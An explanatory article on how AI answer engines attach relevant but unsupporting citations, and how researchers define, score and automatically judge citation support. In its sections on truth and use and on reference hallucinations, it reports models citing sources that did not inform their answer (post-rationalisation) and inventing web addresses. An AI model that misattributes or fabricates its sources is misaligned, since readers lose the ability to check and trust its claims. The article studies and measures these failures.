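# Relevant citations that do not support the claim: how AI systems produce them, how they are measured, and whether training reduces them

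## What it means for a source to support a claim

Many search engines and chatbots now answer questions with a written reply instead of a list of links. A large language model, a program that produces text, writes the reply and adds numbered citations so that readers can check each statement. Sometimes the cited document is real and on the right subject but does not establish what the reply asserted. This kind of citation is relevant but unsupporting, and the problem is easy to miss.

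A source supports a claim if a reader who accepts the source would have to accept the claim. A claim is one checkable assertion, and a sentence can contain several. Researchers differ on how much a reader may infer from the source and on how to treat a sentence that is only partly supported.

### From a question to a cited answer

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the design set out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A retriever ranks passages from a document collection or the web by relevance to the question and returns the top few. The language model, called the generator, then receives the question and those passages and writes the answer. In systems that cite, each passage is numbered, and the generator puts a number after a sentence to mark its source.

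Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, use a small version of this design. They give the model five passages of roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) each. They instruct it to answer only from those passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and reply "I don't know" when the passages are insufficient. The model generates the citation number as text, just as it generates the words before it, and nothing in this basic design compares the finished sentence with the passage. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe other designs, in which the system writes the answer first and then searches for documents to attach to it.

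Suppose someone asks how much traffic crosses an invented bridge, the Tarrow Bridge. The retriever returns several passages, including one from a county museum's page on the bridge's history, which contains the line "The Tarrow Bridge opened on 14 May 1932 and replaced a ferry." The generator writes "The Tarrow Bridge carries about 40,000 vehicles a day" and cites the museum page.

The link opens a readable museum page, and every paragraph is about the right bridge, so the page is relevant to the claim. But it gives no traffic figure and no numbers from which a reader could work one out. The page does not support the claim, because someone could believe every word of it and still not know how many vehicles cross the bridge.

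A checker that looks only at the topic will pass this citation. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each citation separately on whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic, and whether the page supports the specific facts. For the leading commercial models it tested, more than 80% of citations passed the topic check, while between 39% and 77% passed the factual check.

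### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the definition that later studies have borrowed most directly, called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the passage or passages that the system offers as its source, if a generic hearer would affirm, with some chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*."

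The statement "According to the museum page, the Tarrow Bridge opened on 14 May 1932" passes the test, but "According to the museum page, the Tarrow Bridge carries about 40,000 vehicles a day" fails. A reader can tell by checking the page, without knowing how much traffic the bridge carries.

A source can support a claim without stating it word for word. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a Wikipedia paragraph gives George Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the release date of his first solo album, November 1968. The paragraph supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out, since the reader only has to subtract. Other inferences require knowledge from outside the source. A source that gives the running times of three films supports a claim about the total length of the "Lord of the Rings" trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the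 trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this as a hard case, and the "generic hearer" in their definition does not resolve it, because real readers have different background knowledge.

*Advancing ESG Intelligence* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, logical entailment, which counts a citation as correct only if the statement must be true whenever the source is true. Read literally, this would exclude many inferences that ordinary readers make without noticing. The everyday test is looser, but closer to how someone checks a source after following a link.

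Many sentences can be checked against a source only in context. A reader cannot check "It carries about 40,000 a day" without knowing what "it" is and what the 40,000 are. Rashkin and colleagues therefore replace the sentence with an explicature, a paraphrase that has the same meaning in context and can be understood without the conversation. In their example, the reply "he was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released", and the annotator checks that longer sentence against the source. If a sentence has no clear paraphrase, the annotator fails it without checking the source. Support can also depend on when the claim is read. "The bridge opened more than ninety years ago" follows from the museum page in 2026 but did not in 2010.

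In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) apply the same test to cited web pages and read each sentence in the context of the user's question, which can change whether the page supports it. Suppose a user asks about traffic in January, and the cited page gives a yearly average of 40,000 vehicles a day. The reply "about 40,000 vehicles a day" matches the page's figure, but in context it is a claim about January, which the page does not support.

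Under the AIS guidelines, annotators do not count an output as fully attributable if it is misleadingly worded, leaves out important context or changes even a slight detail. They still disagree about borderline cases. One reply named Ann Veneman as the winner of a university award, but the source passage referred to the winner only as "she" and "veneman". Three of five annotators rejected the attribution because they could not be sure that it was the same person.

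### How support fails

The museum page and the traffic figure are an example of the plainest failure, where the source does not contain the fact. Yue, Wang and colleagues call a citation extrapolatory when the reference lacks the information needed to validate the answer (*Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, 2023). In their example, an answer gives the average price of petrol in California as $6.34 a gallon. The cited news page covers petrol prices in the same period and gives a national average of $4.865, but no figure for California.

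Sometimes the source supports only part of the sentence. "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1932 and carries about 40,000 vehicles a day" makes two claims, and the museum page supports the first. The unsupported part can be very small. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a reply describes "You'll Never Walk Alone" as a song from the 1945 Rodgers and Hammerstein musical "Carousel". The source mentions the musical and its composers but not the year, and the annotators marked the reply as not attributable. Liu and colleagues would call this partial support. They also allow partial sources to be combined, so if a second citation leads to a traffic count, the two pages together support the whole bridge sentence. This affects how they compute citation recall and precision, the two standard scores.

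Overstatement is harder to spot because the words of the claim are on the page. Suppose the museum page also has this line: "On summer weekends in the 1980s, as many as 40,000 vehicles a day may have crossed." The answer still reads "The Tarrow Bridge carries about 40,000 vehicles a day." The bridge and the number match, but the answer presents a possibility as a fact, an upper limit as a typical value, and summer weekends in the 1980s as every day in the present.

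Those four changes correspond to four of the five kinds of overstatement that *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes, namely modality, scope, time and number. The fifth is relation, as when a source reports that the town grew after the bridge opened and the answer states that the bridge caused the growth. The paper gives examples from existing collections of cited answers. In one, the passage puts the reproduction number of Ebola (how many people one patient infects on average) at around 1.5 to 2.0, and the claim is that the number is 2.0. In another, the passage reports a trial in children with a particular kind of seizure, and the claim is about patients in general.

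Finally, the source can contradict the claim. The answer might say that the bridge opened in 1934 and cite the museum page, which gives 1932. In an example from Yue and colleagues, an answer puts Germany's 2020 unemployment rate at 4.31% but cites a page that gives 3.81%.

Yue and colleagues sort citations into three classes: attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory. Absence falls under extrapolatory and contradiction under contradictory, but partial coverage and overstatement have no class of their own. Because "attributable" requires full support, they mostly count as extrapolatory, the same class as pages that contain nothing of the claim. A newer scheme for scholarly citations, in *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has six labels and separates more of these cases. The table applies both schemes to the bridge example.

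| What the museum page has | What the answer cites it for | Failure | Class in Yue and colleagues | Label in He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opening date | 40,000 vehicles a day | Fact absent | Extrapolatory | Peripheral |
| The opening date | The opening date and 40,000 vehicles a day | Part covered | Extrapolatory | Partially supported |
| Perhaps as many as 40,000 on summer weekends in the 1980s | 40,000 vehicles a day | Overstated | Extrapolatory | Partially supported |
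| Opened in 1932 | Opened in 1934 | Contradicted | Contradictory | Misreported |

He and colleagues use "contradicted" only when the source reaches the opposite conclusion, so a wrong year counts as misreported. They grade both as major errors, along with peripheral citations, and grade partial support as minor. *SemanticCite* (2025), which describes a citation checker, is similarly lenient about partial support. It classes "exercise guarantees a 50% reduction" in heart disease risk as partially supported by a source that reports "up to 50% in some studies". The same sentence fails under the AIS guidelines. The lenient grade is hard to defend when the missing qualifier is the source's main point, as when a study finds that a drug and a side effect occur together and the answer states that the drug causes the side effect.

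Yue and colleagues acknowledge that complex cases can blur their classes and call such cases very rare. Later audits differ on how common partial support is. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical research questions, labeled 46.7% of 4,649 real citations "partial". Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, graded 761,495 citations from web search systems on a five-level scale and found few intermediate cases. The two studies differ in subject matter and grading scale, so a rate of "unsupported" citations means little unless readers know how the study counted partial support.

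### Truth, existence and use

Suppose the county's traffic counters do record 40,000 vehicles a day on the Tarrow Bridge. The answer is then true, but the museum page it cites still gives a reader no reason to believe the figure. Wallat and colleagues make the same point with the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", cited to a document whose relevant line is "Berlin has the best night-life". The claim is true and the document mentions Berlin, but the document does not establish which city is the capital. For this reason, Wang and colleagues tell their annotators to ignore whether a claim is true in the world.

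A source can also fully support a false claim. If the museum page misprints the opening year as 1923 and the answer repeats it, the page supports the answer even though the year is wrong. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs each answer with a quotation. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted an article containing the company's slogan, and human raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to draw out false answers, raters judged 59.3% of answers from one version of GopherCite both plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful.

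Menick and colleagues told their raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. The verdict then depends on what the rater already knows, so two people reading the same page can reach different verdicts. Rashkin and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving truth and source quality to separate measurements.

A source must exist to support a claim, but its existence doesn't show that it does. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) examines references that lead nowhere and reports that 3–13% of web addresses were fabricated. In the *OpenBioRQ* audit, nearly all the citations existed, except those from one model, but only 37.4% of the real citations fully supported the claim they were attached to.

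The last property is whether the model used the source when it wrote the sentence. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Support is necessary for faithfulness but does not guarantee it. A model could produce the Tarrow Bridge's opening year from its training data and then cite the museum page because it seems to fit. The page would support the sentence without having contributed to it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. A source can also influence a sentence without supporting it. For example, a line calling the bridge "the busiest crossing on the river" might lead the model to write a figure of 40,000 that the page never gives.

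A reader can judge whether a source supports a claim by reading the source, but finding out whether the model used it takes an experiment on the model. Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight", and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of another retrieved passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still in the input and still supported the answer.

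## How citation support is scored

Scoring a system's citations takes hundreds or thousands of checks, so researchers fix a procedure in advance. They split each answer into statements, decide which statements need a citation, pair each statement with its sources, fetch the text of those sources, judge whether the text supports the statement, and combine the verdicts into a score. Researchers can do each step in more than one way, and their choices can change the score of the same answer by tens of percentage points.

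### From an answer to a set of verdicts

The following answer about the Tarrow Bridge has four sentences and six citations to four pages, all of which are about the bridge.

| | Sentence | Pages cited | What those pages contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1932. | A | A, the museum's history page, gives the opening date |
| S2 | It replaced a ferry and now carries about 40,000 vehicles a day. | A, B | A mentions the ferry but gives no traffic figure; B, a traffic survey, gives the figure but has nothing on the ferry |
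| S3 | The county repainted it in 2019. | B, C | C, a maintenance notice, records the repainting; B has nothing on it |
| S4 | It is the longest bridge in the county. | D | D, a walking guide, describes the bridge but gives no lengths |

Two studies from 2023 worked out the scoring rules that much of the later research follows. Liu and colleagues had people score commercial search engines, and Gao, Yen and colleagues automated the scoring in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*.

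Both teams treat each sentence as one statement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can contain several claims, but they used sentences because they knew of no clear linguistic definition of a claim and because other researchers can easily reproduce sentence boundaries.

The teams differ slightly on which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because an obvious fact may not be obvious to every reader. They exempt remarks about the system itself and questions to the user. Gao and colleagues exempt no sentences, since almost every sentence in their answers contained information that needed a source.

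Both teams use the citation markers inside each sentence to pair it with its sources. The search engines that Liu and colleagues studied cite whole web pages. Gao and colleagues have their systems cite 100-word passages from a fixed collection, which are easier for people to check.

Liu and colleagues ask annotators to judge whether a citation supports its claim, using the "according to" test. Gao and colleagues use a natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies whether one text entails another, so their scores depend on how often the model is right.

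### Citation recall and citation precision

Citation recall measures how much of the answer has full support. Annotators consider all the pages cited for a sentence together, and Liu and colleagues then compute:

citation recall = statements that their cited pages fully support ÷ statements that need a citation

On this measure alone, a system could do well by citing every page on the internet after every sentence. Citation precision measures how many of the citations contribute something. Annotators grade each citation as full, partial or no support, and the formula is:

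citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P is the number that partially support their sentence, counted only when the pages cited for that sentence together support it fully and no single page does so alone. Liu and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is high only when both are high.

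Gao and colleagues define the same two scores in a form that a program can compute. Their benchmark is called ALCE, for Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation. Let φ(*p*, *s*) equal 1 if the NLI model finds that text *p* entails statement *s*, and 0 otherwise. For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

- The recall of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
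- The precision of a citation *c* in *C* is 1 if the recall of *s* is 1 and either φ(*c*, *s*) = 1 or φ(the rest of *C* joined together, *s*) = 0. Otherwise it is 0.

A citation counts if the passages cited for a statement, joined together, entail it, and either the citation's own passage entails it alone or the other passages do not. The answer's recall is the average over its statements, and its precision is the average over its citations.

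In the Tarrow answer, page A entails S1 on its own. Pages A and B entail S2 only when joined, so both citations count. Page C entails S3 without page B, and B does not entail S3 on its own, so the citation to B does not count. Page D does not entail S4, so the sentence fails for recall and its citation fails for precision.

Recall is therefore 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. The formulas of Liu and colleagues give the same results, and the F1 is 0.71. A checker that tested only whether each page was about the bridge would give a precision of 6/6, or 100%.

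The two methods give different scores when sources that each support only part of a sentence overlap. Suppose S2 also cited a newspaper article that mentions the ferry. The museum page would lose its credit under ALCE, because the newspaper and the traffic survey together entail the sentence without it. The newspaper would get no credit either, because the museum page and the survey also entail the sentence. Precision for that sentence would fall from 2/2 to 1/3. Liu and colleagues' method would credit all three citations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in ALCE. They needed a model that could recognise partial support to fix it, but they knew of none, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it.

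High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. Gao and colleagues tested a trivial system that copied the first two sentences of the top-ranked passage and cited that passage. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, it scored 98.7% for both citation recall and precision. But its answers contained only 18.9% of the expected facts, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. ALCE therefore includes separate scores for correctness and fluency.

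Later studies have also used these definitions. A survey, *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), lists nine studies that reused ALCE, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) turned ALCE's scores into training rewards in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*.

Researchers do not all use "citation precision" to mean the same thing. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) defines it as the share of cited papers that appear on a reference list of correct papers. Chaganti gave a small model only papers from that list, so precision was necessarily 100%. Yet when the model could see 400 characters of each paper, the papers supported only 37% of the claims it cited them for.

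### How the rules change the score

The next table shows how the Tarrow answer scores under rules that other researchers have used. The answer and its pages are the same as before, except that one page fails to load in each of the last two rows.

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Score separate claims instead of sentences | Recall 4/5, 80% |
| Judge each citation alone and require full support | 2/6 citations, 33% |
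| Require every cited page to support the whole sentence | 1/4 sentences, 25% |
| Judge only the first citation in each sentence, with half credit for partial support | 1.5/4, 38% |
| Page D does not load, and the scorer drops S4 and its citation | Recall 3/3, 100%; precision 4/5, 80% |
| Page C does not load, and the scorer treats it as unsupporting | Recall 2/4, 50%; precision 3/6, 50% |

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes a metric that breaks each sentence into smaller claims and checks each claim against the documents cited for the sentence. This matters most for long sentences. If a sentence makes five claims and the source supports only four, a sentence-level scorer counts the whole sentence as unsupported, while a claim-level scorer counts four claims as supported and one as unsupported. The overall score therefore depends on how finely the scorer divides the text.

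Half credit is a simpler way to recognise partial support. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses it in its track for RAG systems. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Of the 6,742 human judgments in one part of the study, 2,752 were full support, 1,652 partial and 2,338 none. The same judgments give a support rate of 41% if only full support counts, 53% with half credit for partial support, and 65% if partial support counts as full.

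The labels can also mislead. *InsightRAG* (2026) combines full and partial support in its reported "supported" rate, and the partial category includes claims that overstate the paper they cite. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) gives its judge instructions that define "fully supported" as support for "most information in the statement", although they also restrict the label to near-identical wording. Both definitions can pass claims that Liu and colleagues would not count as fully supported.

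*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) rates support from 1 to 5 and relevance to the question on a separate scale. A snippet gets a 2 for support when the annotator can see why the system chose it but cannot be sure that it supports the claim. This comes close to describing a relevant citation that does not support the claim, but averaging the scores would hide such cases.

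Citation support can be scored for each source separately or for all sources together. Onweller and colleagues judge each pairing of a sentence and a page separately, so both citations on S2 fail even though the two pages together support the whole sentence. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* describes an even stricter metric, ARGUE, which requires every cited document to support the full sentence. S3 fails because of its one unnecessary citation.

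TREC judges only the first passage cited for each sentence. In 2024, teams could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, too many for Thakur and colleagues to have people read them all. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues kept the rule in 2025 (*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, 2026). The rule makes the score depend on the order of the citations. If S3 listed page C before page B, the Tarrow answer would score 63% instead of 38% while citing the same pages.

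A scorer could instead check every sentence against all the sources in the answer. If the maintenance notice described the Tarrow Bridge as the county's longest, S4 would pass, even though its citation links to a walking guide that does not establish the claim. This method tests whether the evidence is anywhere in the answer's sources, but not whether it is in the source cited for the sentence.

Writers often put one citation after several related sentences. Upadhyay and colleagues give a sample answer in which three sentences discuss inclusion in sport and only the last has a citation. Under the TREC rules, the two uncited sentences automatically receive "no support". Onweller and colleagues instead check all three sentences against the final citation. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) go further and allow a sentence's citation to appear in an earlier paragraph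 or in a list at the end.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) accepts support for a claim from any citation in the same sentence or the sentence immediately before or after it. When the researchers widened this window from the sentence alone to five sentences on either side, the share of supported claims rose for every system. Part of that rise reflects how people place citations, but a wider window also gives each claim more chances to match a source that the writer never meant for it. Applying a citation to the sentences before it can also lower a score, because a source that supports only the final sentence fails for each earlier one.

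A citation's score can depend on how much of the source the judge reads, because a 100-word passage can lack a fact that appears two paragraphs later on the same page. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) checks statements against the full text of the web page, and *InsightRAG* gives its judge the complete paper. A system can therefore pass *InsightRAG*'s check by citing a long paper and leaving the reader to find the relevant line. Onweller and colleagues instead limit their relevance judge to 5,000 characters, so it can miss relevant material further down a long page.

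**Pages that do not load.** *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) examined why some results were missing from the citation check in *DeepResearch Bench*. Many academic publishers, government agencies and companies block automated readers, so the checker could not open real pages that a person might have opened. In other cases, the model had invented the web address.

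Blocked pages and invented addresses should be treated differently. A blocked page is no evidence against the citation, while an invented address is a definite failure, though a different one from citing a relevant source that does not support the claim. *InsightRAG* marks every reference it cannot verify as unsupported, which penalises systems for citing sites that block scrapers. Leaving these references out of the score can hide fabricated ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* notes that a check that relies on the source's content fails silently when the address is fabricated. If a study reports the number of unreachable pages separately, readers can at least calculate the score both ways.

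*DeepResearch Bench* computes citation accuracy only from statements that have a link, after removing duplicate facts linked to the same URL. A system that cites one easy sentence and leaves twenty others uncited can therefore score 100%. The benchmark also reports the average number of supported citations per task, which would be low for such a system. *ResearcherBench* (2025) similarly reports both "faithfulness", the share of cited claims that their sources support, and "groundedness", how much of the response has citations.

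Penalizing missing citations can change both a model's score and its ranking. In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) scored answers from 0 to 1, once with a penalty for missing citations and once with uncited statements left out. LongCite-9B, a model trained to answer with citations, scored 0.564 with the penalty and 0.843 without it. Llama-3-70b ranked above GPT-4o with the penalty (0.909 against 0.898) but below it without the penalty (0.926 against 0.949).

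### CiteEval's case against scoring entailment alone

Xu and colleagues argue that a citation can be poor even when the cited text entails the statement. An entailment test checks only the sources the system cited, not the others it retrieved. In one of their examples, a system cites a science-fiction film script for a statement about inertia. The script supports the statement, so the citation gets full marks, even if the system had a more reliable source available.

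The test can also be too harsh. A partially supporting citation may get the lowest precision score even when no retrieved source would have supported the claim better. Xu and colleagues argue that such a citation still helps the reader more than no citation.

Their remaining objection concerns sentences that should not have a citation because they don't come from a retrieved document, such as a restatement of the question, a total calculated from figures earlier in the answer, or a statement that no answer was found. Xu and colleagues had people annotate answers, and 13% of the statements came from the question, earlier parts of the answer or the model's memory.

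CiteEval has annotators read everything the system retrieved and work in three steps. First, they decide where each statement came from and set aside any that did not come from the retrieved documents. Second, they edit the citations for the remaining statements. They can delete a citation that is misleading, redundant or worse than an available alternative, and add one to supply missing evidence, replace a weak source or increase credibility. Third, they rate the original citations from 1 to 5. In an automatic version, a language model carries out the same steps.

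Xu and colleagues tested the automatic version of CiteEval by comparing its scores with human ratings of 1,000 answers. The correlation for single statements was 0.731, compared with 0.409 for recall computed with the NLI model that ALCE uses. Part of this gap comes from the stronger judge, since an entailment-style recall score computed with GPT-4o reached 0.607. The human raters also followed CiteEval's guidelines, so they rewarded the same qualities that the automatic version measures.

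To show how CiteEval handles partial support, Xu and colleagues use the example of a sentence stating that a network hub repeats everything it receives, whereas a switch can direct traffic. The best available source covers only the hub. Citing that source may lead readers to trust the claim about the switch too, but removing the citation would make the whole sentence look unsupported. CiteEval lets annotators add a special citation, numbered zero, to mark the part that came from the model's memory. Xu and colleagues argue that the sentence should not receive the top rating even when it cites the best available source, because readers still cannot verify all of it.

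The 1-to-5 rating is less useful for counting relevant but unsupporting citations, because a 3 can mean either that important evidence is missing or that the evidence is complete but several citations are unnecessary. The edits separate these cases better, but annotators use "misleading" for irrelevant citations and "missing evidence" for statements that lack full support. A relevant citation that does not support the claim fits neither label well. A verdict on whether the source supports the claim is a more direct way to count such citations.

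## How well automatic judges tell support from shared subject matter

People can judge whether a page supports a claim, but the work is slow. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at about $15 an hour for around 15 examples. Most studies therefore use a program, called an automatic judge. If the judge accepts pages that share the claim's subject but don't support it, the measured failure rate will be too low.

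### What each judge computes

Word overlap is the simplest score. One version, the Jaccard score, divides the number of distinct words that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Take the claim "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1932." A page with the line "The Tarrow Bridge opened in 1934" contradicts the claim but shares five of seven distinct words with it, and scores 0.71. A page with the line "The county inaugurated the Tarrow Bridge in 1932" supports the claim but shares only five of eight, and scores 0.63.

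Embedding similarity can match texts that say similar things in different words. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. "Inaugurated" and "opened" count as close, but so do "1932" and "1934", and one wrong year barely changes the embedding of a whole passage. BERTScore gives each word its own embedding, which takes account of the surrounding words. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities.

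These scores rise when two texts share words and subjects, but none of them measures whether the source establishes the claim. A claim usually shares words and subjects with a page that supports it, but it also shares them with a near-miss passage, which has the same people, events or wording but lacks the fact needed.

The remaining judges learn from examples of support. An NLI model, such as the one in ALCE, assigns a probability to each of three verdicts: entailment, contradiction and neither. MiniCheck is trained specifically to check generated claims against documents and can read longer sources than a typical NLI model. An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that takes the claim, the source and written instructions, and returns a label or a number.

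*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) compares eight automatic scorers on three tasks that researchers often treat as one. The first task is to find the passage that a sentence came from. The second is to predict whether people judged that the cited evidence supported a generated sentence. The third is to predict human verdicts on short claims in VitaminC, a dataset in which small factual edits change whether the evidence supports the claim.

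For the second and third tasks, they report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported pair above a randomly chosen unsupported one. If two supported pairs score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unsupported pairs score 0.7 and 0.2, the supported pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect scorer gets 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. AUROC is calculated without a cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", so a scorer with a high AUROC can still give bad verdicts if the user sets the cut-off badly.

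On VitaminC, word overlap, embeddings and BERTScore had AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.63, while the two NLI models and MiniCheck scored between 0.81 and 0.89. The ranking was very different on the passage-finding task, in which Ding and colleagues mixed the passages behind each answer with five distractors chosen for their high word overlap. MPNet, an embedding model, put a correct passage first 93% of the time, compared with 78% for word overlap and 59% for an NLI model. But its AUROC on VitaminC was only 0.61, so it was poor at detecting when a passage did not support the claim.

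### AttributionBench

By 2024, researchers had tried NLI models, prompted LLMs and specially trained checkers as judges, but on different data and with different labels. Li and colleagues combined human judgments from seven existing datasets and reduced them to two labels, attributable and not attributable. The datasets include the search engine answers that Liu and colleagues had collected, answers to questions written by subject experts, short factual answers, long-form answers and dialogue. Each label covers half the examples.

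The benchmark has 13,322 training examples and two test sets. One test set contains 1,610 examples from the four datasets used for training, and the other contains 1,686 from the remaining three datasets. The main score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. Random guessing would score about 50%.

After further training on the benchmark, GPT-3.5 scored 77.7% on the first test set and 81.9% on the second. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step but without further training, scored 73.3% and 78.9%. Results varied much more between datasets than between good models, and no model scored above 62% on the expert questions.

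The prompted models mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. On the search engine answers, where half of the examples were unsupported, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning accepted about two-thirds of the unsupported claims and rejected 7% of the supported ones. Step-by-step reasoning cut the first figure to 39% but raised the second to 17%. When Li and colleagues wrote stricter prompts for GPT-3.5, they saw a similar trade-off between the two kinds of error and little improvement in the overall score.

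Li and colleagues then read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors. In 66% of them, the model had overlooked or misread a detail such as a number, a name, an event or a logical connection. In one example, the claim was that a man had been an important Party member "but became a traitor". The evidence described the same man, who seemed to have been a Party leader and fell out of favour with the regime. GPT-3.5 treated falling out of favour as becoming a traitor and accepted the claim.

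Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators and the model had different information. Annotators had often read the whole web page, while the model received only an extract. For example, annotators marked as supported a claim that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002, but the extract alone did not establish this. A judge that follows its instructions correctly is scored as wrong on such examples, so part of the gap between 80% and 100% comes from the labels.

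### The same judge on different datasets

Ding and colleagues reused the 1,610 examples from the first AttributionBench test set and added HAGRID, another set of long answers with human labels, as an outside check. The table gives the AUROC of each scorer, with VitaminC for comparison. "Search engines" is the data from Liu and colleagues, and LFQA is a set of long-form answers. Ding and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as an LLM judge on 120 examples sampled from each of the first four datasets.

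| Scorer | AttributedQA (short claims) | LFQA | Search engines | ExpertQA | HAGRID | VitaminC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Embeddings (MiniLM) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Embeddings (MPNet) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Overlap and embeddings combined | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
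| NLI model trained on MNLI | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| NLI model trained on FEVER | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| MiniCheck | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| LLM judge (Claude Opus 4.8) | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.73 | – | – |

The NLI model trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs, was the best of the eight automatic scorers on short claims but close to chance on LFQA. BERTScore showed the opposite pattern. The two datasets' rankings of the eight scorers were closer to opposite than to identical (Kendall's τ of −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse).

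The drop to 0.53 is specific to that one trained model, or checkpoint. On LFQA, the NLI model trained on FEVER, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, reached 0.72 and MiniCheck reached 0.85, so entailment models as a class can handle the dataset.

Long answers don't explain the collapse either, because the MNLI model was the best scorer on HAGRID, whose answers are also long. HAGRID's evidence is short, though, while LFQA's averages 321 words over about 14 sentences. A model trained on short pairs may struggle to combine so many sentences. Ding and colleagues treat the link with evidence length as only a correlation. Doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference, and among examples with evidence of similar length, it still scored 0.93 on AttributedQA but 0.60 on ExpertQA.

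BERTScore and word overlap score highly on LFQA even though neither tests for support, probably because the supported sentences in LFQA stay close to the wording of their evidence and the unsupported ones do not. In VitaminC, the unsupported claims differ from their evidence by small edits, and the same methods do little better than chance. If this explanation is right, a word-matching method's good result depends more on how easy a dataset's unsupported examples are to spot than on how well the method detects support.

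Regret is the AUROC lost by choosing one scorer instead of the best scorer for a dataset. MiniCheck had the lowest average regret across the four AttributionBench datasets, at 0.044, although it was not the best scorer on any of them. When Ding and colleagues picked the scorer with the best average on three datasets and used it on the fourth, the average regret was 0.172. For example, when AttributedQA was the fourth dataset, they picked BERTScore, which scored 0.69 there, over the MNLI model, which scored 0.90. On eight other datasets, with 7,336 examples, four different scorers each came first at least once.

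The LLM judge always scored well above chance. It clearly led on ExpertQA, but BERTScore beat it on LFQA and on the search engine answers. It cost about 100 times as much as the other scorers and returned no usable score for 72 of the 480 examples. When Ding and colleagues gave those examples a neutral score of 0.5, the judge's range fell from 0.73–0.92 to 0.71–0.89. The test may have understated the judge's ability on LFQA, because the judge received at most 1,500 characters of evidence, less than a typical LFQA source.

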